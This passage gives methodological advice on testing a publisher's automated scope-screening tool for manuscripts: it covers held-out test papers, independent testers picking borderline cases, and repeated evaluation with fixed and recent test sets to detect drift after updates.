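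The test manuscripts should be separate from those used to train the tool or set its threshold. For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues also call for independent testers, who look for the limits of a model's performance as well. A publisher could ask editors who weren't involved in building its tool to choose the test papers that fall just outside its scope, since the developers may think only of cases they have already handled.

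The developer should repeat the evaluation after every change to the corpus, catalogue, embedding model or threshold. One part of the test should stay the same so that results can be compared before and after an update. Another should use recent submissions, newly labelled by editors. If error rates stay steady on the fixed part but rise on the recent submissions, the manuscripts or the editors' idea of scope have probably changed, and the tool may need a newer corpus even though the update did no harm.
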